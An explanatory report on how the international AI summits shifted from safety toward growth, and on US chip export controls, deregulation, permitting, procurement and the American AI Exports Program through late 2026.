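# Industrial policy, chip export controls and deregulation at AI summits

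## What AI summits are, and what industrial policy and export controls mean

An AI summit is a gathering, called by a government or attended by its leaders, to announce or negotiate policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The series that made the term familiar began at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. That first summit was about how governments should handle the safety risks of the most capable AI models of the day, known as frontier models. Later summits have given more room to growth, investment and national advantage. Governments use them to promise industrial policy, meaning measures to build up their own AI industries, and many also promise to regulate AI developers lightly. The United States, meanwhile, restricts foreign sales of the specialised chips that AI runs on, which is a form of export control.

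### International summits and national ones

The United Kingdom (AI Safety Summit), South Korea (AI Seoul Summit), France (AI Action Summit) and India (AI Impact Summit) have hosted the international series, in that order. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). No treaty underlies the series, and each host picks the name and the agenda. The names hint at how the hosts' interests have changed.

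Each summit ends with a declaration that governments sign but no court can enforce. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed to study the risks of frontier models together. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement on the second, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither. More than 90 countries attended the Paris summit, according to the Australian Government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025). China signed the statement there, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. In New Delhi, all three were among the 87 countries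 that endorsed the declaration, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund, according to the text published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Its wording is soft even compared with the other declarations. For example, the governments "take note of" a charter on sharing AI resources and describe it as voluntary and non-binding.

At a national summit, the guests are mostly companies, and the government announces its own decisions without negotiating with foreign delegations. On 23 July 2025, the All-In Podcast (a show by technology investors) and the Hill & Valley Forum (a network that links Congress with Silicon Valley) hosted a summit in Washington called "Winning the AI Race". President Donald Trump signed three executive orders there, shortly after his administration released its AI Action Plan, as Nextgov reported in *Trump signs 3 executive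 orders to advance AI* (2025). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, so a national summit can immediately change what officials do, which an international declaration cannot.

The White House gathering on 29 September 2026 was smaller, a lunch for 31 guests according to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord that day.

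| Date | Place and host | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| **International series** | | |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park; United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul; South Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris; France | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
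| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi; India | AI Impact Summit Declaration |
| **US national gatherings** | | |
| 23 July 2025 | Washington; All-In Podcast and Hill & Valley Forum | AI Action Plan and three executive orders |
| 29 September 2026 | White House; President Trump | Voluntary accord with AI companies |

AI also takes up a growing share of meetings outside the series. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes three such meetings held within about six weeks. Leaders of the G7, a club of rich democracies, had a working lunch with AI executives at Évian in France, all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and China held its World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. In June the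 US State Department hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership meant to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, which grew to 24 signatories. The groups overlap, as when India joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of its own summit (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

### What governments can do: build up, hold back, leave alone, check first

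**Industrial policy** is government action meant to build up chosen industries, through money, permits, purchasing, trade rules or infrastructure. A town council practises it on a small scale when it offers a car company cheap land and a few years without local taxes in return for a factory. Two of the three orders that Trump signed in July 2025 are examples, one meant to help companies build and the other to help them sell. In the first, he told agencies to speed up permits for the energy infrastructure that AI computing needs. In the second, he told the Commerce and State departments to promote the American AI stack abroad. The AI stack is the set of layers that an AI service needs: chips, data centres, cloud software, models and applications.

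An **export control** is a rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology to certain buyers or countries without a licence. For example, an American may own military-grade night-vision goggles but needs a government licence to post them to a cousin overseas. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for AI chips. It decides which chips need a licence largely by how fast they calculate. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and much of the politics concerns how they use that discretion.

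**Light regulation** means relying on existing law and voluntary commitments instead of new binding duties for AI developers. Film ratings in the United States work this way. The studios' trade association runs the system and no federal law requires studios to take part, but ordinary law on fraud and obscenity still applies. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI is also voluntary. Developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence or permit. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), companies promised in the September accord to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called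 the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can sue over it. The signatories accepted that it might later make sense to turn these steps into law.

In a federal country, states can pass strict laws where the national government has passed none. Supporters of light regulation therefore often want pre-emption, meaning a federal law or order that displaces state laws on the same matter. In July 2025, Trump called for a single federal standard that would override the states.

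A **precautionary rule** requires safeguards or proof of safety before harm has been shown. For example, a company may not sell a new drug until a regulator has reviewed trial evidence on whether it is safe and works. The EU's AI Act sets such rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, though the EU has delayed them by 16 months. The usual reason for such rules is that clear evidence of a danger may come too late to act on, as the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in its first report, which Tanner and colleagues summarise. But these rules also delay harmless products, and people who think the delay does too much harm often appeal to the race argument, the claim that a country must not slow its AI development because a rival would take the lead. Trump made this argument in September 2026, when he described a contest between the United States and China with a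 winner, a loser and no second place.

### How a chip gets from a drawing to an AI model

An AI model is a very long list of numbers. To produce a word, a computer multiplies those numbers by other numbers that stand for the text so far, and adds up the results. A step that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 new ones needs a million multiplications, because each new number is a sum of 1,000 products. A large model has many such steps, most of them far bigger, and repeats them for every word it writes.

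This is manageable because none of the million multiplications has to wait for any other. The main processor in a laptop is good at long chains of operations in which each depends on the last. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that work side by side, with very fast memory next to them to supply data. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best-known example. GPU stands for "graphics processing unit", because the design began as a way to draw video games.

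Developers need these chips both to train models and to let people use them. In training, they process enormous amounts of text with a model and adjust its numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Once the model is trained, they need chips every time somebody uses it. Compute is the amount of processing power available for both jobs. With more of it, a developer can train larger models, try more ideas and serve more customers, so officials who want to speed up or slow down a country's AI tend to start with chips.

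Five kinds of company stand between the first drawing and the finished model:

1. The designer works out the chip's circuits. Nvidia and AMD, both American, are the main firms that design AI chips for sale, and people call them chip makers even though other companies do the manufacturing. Google and Amazon design chips of their own, mainly for their own data centres. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer.
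2. The foundry manufactures the chip, building up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips; Samsung and Intel compete with it. A few memory companies, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, supply the fast memory.
3. The maker of chip-making machines equips the foundry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. American and Japanese firms, among them Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, lead in the machines for many other steps.
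4. The cloud company buys finished chips by the tens of thousands, installs them in data centres and rents out their time. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest.
5. The AI developer uses rented chips, or its own, to train and run models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use, while Google is designer, cloud company and developer at once.

A government has the most leverage over the first three steps because so few firms carry them out. A rule that binds a handful of large companies, with lawyers and shipping records, covers most of the world's supply, so officials don't need to inspect thousands of workshops. A buyer who cannot get a licence has few other suppliers, since a rival to TSMC or ASML would take many years to build. Chips are also easier to control because they have to be physically shipped, while a research paper or a model with published weights can be sent across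 a border in moments.

Export controls on chips have limits. No single country controls the whole supply chain, so Washington needs the cooperation of the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments, or some legal power over their companies. Chips are also small and valuable enough to smuggle. And cloud companies can sell remote access, which lets a customer in one country use chips in another while only data crosses the border. Because there are so few firms, each one matters a great deal to the government that regulates it. At the White House lunch in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat to Trump's right.

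Further down the chain, computing power is concentrated in two countries. The UN panel put the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and China's at 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. This concentration is the background to sovereign AI, a country's aim to have AI infrastructure or models under its own control.

### Fewer rules at home, more rules at the border

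Deregulation and export controls are in tension, because the United States applies a kind of rule to AI chips that it declines to apply to AI models. In July 2025 Trump credited American success to companies being free of "horrible, foolish regulation", and in June 2026 he ruled out compulsory licences for frontier models. Yet his government, like the one before it, requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. An export licence is in effect a precautionary rule, since the exporter must get permission first and no official has to prove that the particular buyer would do harm.

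The race argument lets a government support both light regulation and export controls without seeing a conflict. On this view, domestic rules slow American developers and export controls slow Chinese ones, so both policies widen the American lead. The position is coherent if the main danger is that China gets ahead. It is much less coherent if frontier models are dangerous whoever builds them, because a lead doesn't make the leader's own models safe. Chip makers object to the export controls instead, because they see an export licence as regulation like any other and it reduces their sales.

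The US government's industrial policy conflicts with its export controls, because it also wants the world to buy American. At the New Delhi summit Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, urged other countries to build their sovereign AI on American technology and called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic. Nolan reported that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the same summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". Export controls give some support to Mensch's concern, because a foreign ministry that sees Washington refuse chips to one country has to consider, before it signs a contract, whether its own supply could stop too.

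## How the summits turned from safety to competitiveness

The host of a summit has a lot of power over its outcome, even though no guest has to agree to anything. The host picks the title and agenda, decides who is invited, and drafts the text that other governments sign or refuse. It can also time its own announcements for when the world's press is there. Each new host since 2023 has used these powers to put a little less weight on safety and a little more on growth.

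### How a host steers a summit

Most of the drafting of a summit declaration is finished before leaders arrive. For Paris, the EU's member states began a written vote on endorsing the French text on 5 February 2025 and finished it the next evening, all in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The version sent to delegations on 7 February, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had only a small change to the title, and the summit opened on 10 February. By then, a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it, but it is probably too late to write a different one. Bletchley was similar, since the UK government (2023) announced the agreement on the first of the summit's two days.

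The choice of participants also mattered. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but it is not on the list that the UK government (2023) published for a smaller session the next day, where governments and companies agreed to work together on testing new models. That list has ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Six months later the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, in which they promised to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that China would have found hard to accept. India's summit, by contrast, admitted 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and its size would have made quiet talks about model testing difficult.

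Both host and guest governments time announcements to coincide with the summits. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety two days before Bletchley opened. On the eve of the Paris summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. In New Delhi, American officials promoted a programme for exporting the American AI stack, with new financing and a "Tech Corps" inside the Peace Corps to help foreign customers install it.

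### What governments signed

In 2023 the governments at Bletchley wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control", meaning models that do not do what people intend. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* also places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of frontier models, who should test them and be open about their plans. It also favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, so growth was already a consideration, though secondary to safety.

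At Seoul, innovation and inclusivity became goals on the same level as safety. The leaders called the three "inter-related" in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and the word "catastrophic" disappeared. Yet Seoul produced the most concrete safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the level of risk it considers intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On the second day, ministers agreed to work out when the risks of a frontier model count as severe. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* noted that their statement lacked specifics, but they planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called the agreements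 the beginning of "phase two of the AI safety agenda".

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its signatories listed access first among their priorities, followed by openness and trust, innovation, jobs, the environment and international cooperation. In a short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", they praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and singled out one risk, AI's effect on the reliability of information (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Most of the practical measures concern other things: a platform to fund public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs.

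The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The governments wrote instead about "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which they valued because it builds trust and so increases the benefits of AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration is also the only one of the four to mention "national sovereignty", which the signatories promised to respect as they cooperate. That phrase suits governments that want AI under their own control, as well as the United States, which does not want an international body making rules for its companies.

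| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | "Broad range of risks"; support for safety institutes | Risks to reliable information; a nod to earlier safety work | "Security" and trust, with no mention of risk |
| Growth | Regulation should be "pro-innovation" | Innovation as a goal alongside safety | Conditions for innovation, without market concentration | Wide adoption as a source of development |
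| Access | Help for developing countries | Bridge divides between and within countries | First on the list of priorities | Affordable access to AI resources |
| National control | Rules may differ with national circumstances | Rules should work together across borders | Countries should own their transition strategies | Respect for "national sovereignty" |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
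| US, UK and China | All three | US and UK | China | All three |

Press reports give different totals for the New Delhi Declaration because governments kept joining after the summit closed. On 21 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two international organisations, 88 in all (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91 (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), which the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) still gave in the second half of March. The official list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries, 90 of them countries.

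### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance, the US vice-president, spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day of the Paris summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not about safety, which he noted had given an earlier summit its name. He thought that conferences on new technology are usually too cautious, and that this would be an especially bad mistake with AI. He said restrictions would hold back a promising technology and protect the companies already on top. He then made four points, which Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives in full.

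He started with American leadership, saying that the United States has every layer of the AI stack and that his government would make sure the most powerful AI systems are built there, with chips designed and manufactured in America. Manufacturing the chips there was still a goal, since TSMC was making most of them in Taiwan. He wanted other countries as partners, on the condition that their regulation encourages AI development "rather than strangles it".

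Vance's second argument, and the one that made headlines, was that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He credited American success to an open regulatory environment and cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half in the United States. He cited two European laws as warnings. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms police content, and he said the GDPR, a privacy law, costs small firms so much that some block European users. He added that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

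This evidence only weakly supports the conclusion. The United States also has deep capital markets and the largest cloud companies, which would attract investment under many different rules. Neither of the laws he named is an AI law, and the EU's AI Act could hardly have done damage yet, because its first prohibitions had taken effect only nine days earlier. The GDPR example does show that compliance costs can fall hardest on small firms, which is a problem for anyone designing AI rules.

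Vance made two further arguments. He said that regulation also holds back energy, and that some of America's friends were driving reliable power off their grids while AI needed more of it. The future of AI, he said, would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often came from companies that already led the market, and that when such a company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. That is a fair question to put to a lobbyist, and ten AI companies had taken part in the Bletchley summit. But a company may back a good rule for selfish reasons, so its support doesn't mean the rule is unnecessary. The signatories of the Paris statement were also worried about dominant companies, and listed "avoiding market concentration" among their aims. They disagreed with Vance about whether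 rules cause the problem or help to solve it.

Vance's third point was about ideology and censorship. He said American AI should be free of political bias, and he mocked image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man. He accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He said the United States would protect its AI and chips from theft and misuse and "close pathways to adversaries" who wanted them. He did not name China, but his warning about cheap, subsidised 5G equipment left little doubt that he meant it.

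Finally, he promised that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, that schools would teach students to use it, and that workers would have a say in major policy decisions. He offered no evidence for his prediction about jobs. Towards the end he conceded that safety concerns still mattered, but he thought it was time to focus on the opportunity.

Supporters heard Vance's February 2025 speech as a rejection of precaution. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised a vision of "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may build without first asking permission. That fits what Vance said about regulation, but he also wanted things that require a good deal of government. Making chips on American soil usually takes industrial policy, and keeping those chips from adversaries takes export controls. The speech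 thus already contained the three tools of the American approach, deregulation, industrial policy and export controls, five months before Trump signed the orders that put much of that approach into effect.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

As far as the public record shows, the two refusals had different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the Paris statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. In the same week, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

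Washington gave no comparable explanation at the time. Vance's speech is probably the best guide to its reasons, and several parts of the statement clash with it. The signatories committed to a global dialogue on AI governance under the United Nations, made the environment one of their main priorities, and put inclusion and sustainability in the title. The only international rules Vance had asked for were ones that would encourage AI development. This suggests that a softer text might have won an American signature, as one did a year later in New Delhi.

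The split in Paris seemed to extend beyond Washington and Brussels. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a "widening three-way rift" over the technology, with China, which signed the summit declaration, as the third side.

### The Washington summit of July 2025

The private organisers of the 23 July 2025 gathering, the All-In Podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, had no foreign governments to persuade. Both were closer to the administration than the invitation suggested. David Sacks, one of the podcast's four hosts, was then Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Jacob Helberg, a co-founder of the forum, later ran the Pax Silica partnership from the State Department.

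Trump gave the main speech. Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also appeared, as did the heads of the two big American chip makers, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Trump promised that America would win the AI race. He also argued that developers cannot be expected to pay for every article or book a model learns from, which pleased AI companies and annoyed publishers.

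Two of the orders he signed, on permits and on exports of the AI stack, carried out what Vance had said in Paris about energy and making American technology the world's standard. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", followed from Vance's remarks on bias. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and so uses the government's purchasing power to influence how companies build their models. This is an odd fit for a day devoted to deregulation, although the order binds only companies that want federal contracts. The AI Action Plan covered much more ground than the orders.

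Vance's promises to workers got no order of their own that day.

### Shanghai and Shenzhen

Three days after Trump's event, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that autumn at the meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 Pacific economies. Trump skipped the leaders' portion of that meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note. The founding agreement was signed at the next World AI Conference, held from 17 to 20 July 2026.

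That conference was both a trade fair and a diplomatic event. Five ministries and agencies ran it with the Shanghai government, and officials expected more than 1,400 guests, 140 forums and 300 product launches. The state planning agency published a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, from computing to security governance. Chinese officials presented their country as a partner that would help others build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. In doing so, China was competing for the loyalty of countries that feel left out.

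How well it works is uncertain. Participants in a closed discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined the new organisation, and some thought it was more for show than for making commitments. The participants thought the models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download were of more practical help.

Trump spoke to the leaders at the following APEC summit, in Shenzhen, on 19 November 2026. He called AI "super intelligence", described it as "almost completely good" and said that the world must manage its "bad elements" very carefully. He also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes this from notes that the White House press pool circulated, and Bloomberg's report in Business Standard, *Trump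 warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), has the same words.

Kommersant's *Трамп пообещал заблокировать любое «глобалистское регулирование» ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that cites CBS News, and *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu, say that Trump opposes "globalist" rather than "robust" regulation. The difference matters somewhat, because "robust" would cover strong rules from anybody, including Congress, while "globalist" refers to rules from international bodies. The reports with "robust" may all rely on the same pool notes, so their number is weak evidence for that wording, and Trump's next words, "we won't allow that to happen", fit a threat from abroad rather better. Either way, the position was not new. His government had already chosen voluntary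 measures at home, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the New Delhi summit that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI.

Trump named no rule he would withdraw and announced no new order, at least in the passages the press pool sent out. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had added a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries.

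Xi, speaking to the same leaders, called for wider use of AI and freer cross-border data flows, and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. He also urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If that report is right, Xi raised safety cooperation while Trump warned against rules. Such calls are easy for a government to make, however, and the two leaders' economic messages had a lot in common.

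### How far safety has receded

Observers usually describe the summits as having moved from safety to adoption and growth. As early as February 2025, NPR introduced a report by Shivaram (2025) by saying that the series was "becoming less and less about safety". After the New Delhi summit, Brookings saw a shift towards spreading AI and using it to develop economies. The summit texts support this reading, as does the fate of the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul. The Pax Silica summit of June 2026 also supports it. There, the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership", a name that resembles the language of Vance's speech.

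Safety may not have disappeared from the summits, but its mention in the later texts is weak evidence of that. The Paris signatories praised the two earlier summits for their work on safety, and the New Delhi text has a section on secure and trusted AI. But a government can endorse "trustworthy" AI without doing anything differently, and the New Delhi section offers a voluntary collection of tools and good practices, whereas Seoul's ministers had discussed limits.

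The United States, which had refused to sign the Paris text, joined China and the EU in endorsing the New Delhi one. Brookings took this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding international rules. That seems right, but the endorsement is evidence about cooperation, not safety. Washington had changed its position less than the summit text had changed in its favour.

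The better evidence that governments still care about safety lies outside the summit declarations. The Bletchley summit led to an International AI Safety Report, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads its expert panel, presented the latest edition in New Delhi. The American AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still convenes an international network of such institutes. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. That summer the US government even put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which it would not have done if it thought only about growth. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries in Pax Silica then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

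Work on safety continued, mostly among technical staff and security officials, while the leaders' speeches and the documents they signed focused on growth. One reason may be that the summit series now includes many countries that have little AI of their own. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

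## How governments support their AI industries at home and abroad

To produce the growth that leaders promise at summits, governments can speed up building permits, buy AI products, share computing power, give or lend money, and help companies sell abroad. The United States does all of these. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 federal actions, according to Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’* (2025).

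The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, has three pillars. The innovation pillar covers deregulation (including pressure on states with strict AI laws), open models, research and the government's own use of AI. The infrastructure pillar covers permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and the training of electricians and other trades. The international pillar combines export promotion with export controls. The plan comes with no budget, because Congress controls federal spending. Trump's orders on permits and exports likewise apply only "subject to the availability of appropriations". This is one reason the American approach relies so heavily on permits, purchasing and loans.

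### Permits, land and power

Large construction projects in the United States often need federal permits, for example to fill a wetland or cross federal land. Before granting one, an agency must normally study the environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act, which can take years. In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told agencies to shorten the process for "qualifying projects", which can be data centres, the power plants that serve them or chip factories. A project qualifies if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, roughly what 80,000 American homes use. Four cabinet members can also approve projects for the shorter process that meet neither test.

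Agencies speed up environmental reviews in several ways. They can skip the full study by applying a categorical exclusion, a standing finding that a type of work does not normally harm the environment. They can publish a timetable for each review on a public dashboard. Officials who protect endangered species can assess ten years of similar construction at once instead of site by site. Federal aid that covers less than half of a project's cost will not normally trigger a study under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Interior and Energy departments also look for federal sites to offer developers, and the Defense Department may lease out land on military bases.

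The order to speed up approval of data centres costs the Treasury almost nothing, but it can save companies a lot of money. If a company has already spent $5 billion on a site and could earn 8% on that money elsewhere, a year's delay costs it about $400 million. In return, the government expects AI capacity to be built in the United States. People who live near the site lose a chance to object. The order has limited reach because many data centres stand on private land, where county officials, state regulators and the local power company decide how fast a project moves.

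### The government as a customer

Taxpayers directly fund government purchasing, which gives an AI company revenue and a customer whose name impresses others. The Action Plan calls for a "procurement toolbox" from which any federal agency could choose among several AI models, and for agencies to give frontier language models to all staff whose work could benefit from them. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for one dollar, presumably hoping that agencies would later pay full price.

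The US government wants more from AI companies than working products. Trump's order on "woke AI" demands that language models be politically neutral, and the Action Plan proposes agreements that would give the military priority access to cloud companies' computing resources in a national emergency.

### Shared compute

University researchers and small companies often cannot afford large numbers of AI chips, and cloud companies often want long contracts. The US National Science Foundation's pilot, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers free computing time, models and data, some of it from technology companies. The Action Plan would make the pilot permanent. It would also encourage a financial market for compute, like those for oil or grain, in which a start-up could buy processing time for tomorrow or fix a price for next year. The government hopes these measures will increase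 research and competition.

India subsidises compute more directly. Under its IndiaAI Mission, private cloud companies supply the chips and the government pays part of the rental price. Approved start-ups and researchers pay about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour for a GPU. The risk is that officials may choose the wrong users, since they have to guess which projects deserve GPU time.

### Grants, loans and shares

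Chip factories have received the largest American grants. Congress set aside $39 billion for them in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and added a 25% tax credit for construction costs, which it raised to 35% in 2025. The government expects factories, jobs and a supply of chips that a war over Taiwan could not cut off. The Trump administration also wants a financial return, and in August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel in exchange for grants the company had not yet received. It still funds research under the same act. In October 2026, for example, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent for up to $389 million with four companies, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026).

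Trump's permitting order told the Commerce Department to launch a data centre initiative that "could include" loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. An offtake agreement is an advance promise to buy a project's output, which makes it easier for the builder to borrow.

### The American AI exports programme

Trump created the American AI Exports Program with *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up, but the department did not open applications until 1 April 2026, more than eight months later. The call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026) describes how the programme works:

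1. Companies form a consortium that can supply all five layers of an AI service: hardware and cloud, data, models, security, and applications. An American company leads it as the "anchor member".
2. The consortium shows where its products come from. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and an American-owned company should own the model or, if the model is open-weight, deploy and support it. No partner may be Chinese, and neither may an open-weight model in the package.
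3. It names a target country or region. It doesn't need a buyer yet, but its case is stronger where a customer is choosing between American and Chinese technology.
4. Commerce checks within 14 business days that the proposal is complete, and aims to decide within 60 days after that whether the package serves the national interest. Officials use no scoring formula and can accept any number.
5. Accepted packages go on a "menu" that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. The consortium gets introductions, faster review of export licences and priority referral to federal lenders.

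Commerce can accept packages that fail the 51% rule for hardware, which many might struggle to meet because most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. It can also let a foreign company lead on hardware or models in that company's home country, as a "national champion". GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) suggests that Mistral could be the national champion in a package for France.

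The government gives the companies no grants and does not promise a licence or a loan. Any loan would come mainly from bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods. The bank has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, but this is a legal limit, and each deal must still meet the bank's lending standards. The think tank IFP calls the programme's own resources modest. If a buyer defaults, American taxpayers bear the loss. The government hopes that foreign countries will come to rely on American rather than Chinese technology.

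Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the 30 June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the internal estimate (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026), but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more. Either way, the number is a poor measure of success because it costs a company little to apply.

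On 16 November 2026, about two months later than the call's timetable implied, Commerce chose 33 consortia. Only 19 companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that Salesforce also leads one, with a package built around its own cloud software and AI agents. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the department now uses in place of "AI".) Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply with a single foreign deal and supply only the layers it needs.

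So far the programme has produced a list of approved sellers, and the announcement named no buyers. The largest recent chip deal seems to have been made outside the programme. On 23 November the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, with rules on physical and remote access and checks on customers. The department compared the deal to earlier ones in the Gulf and did not mention the exports programme.

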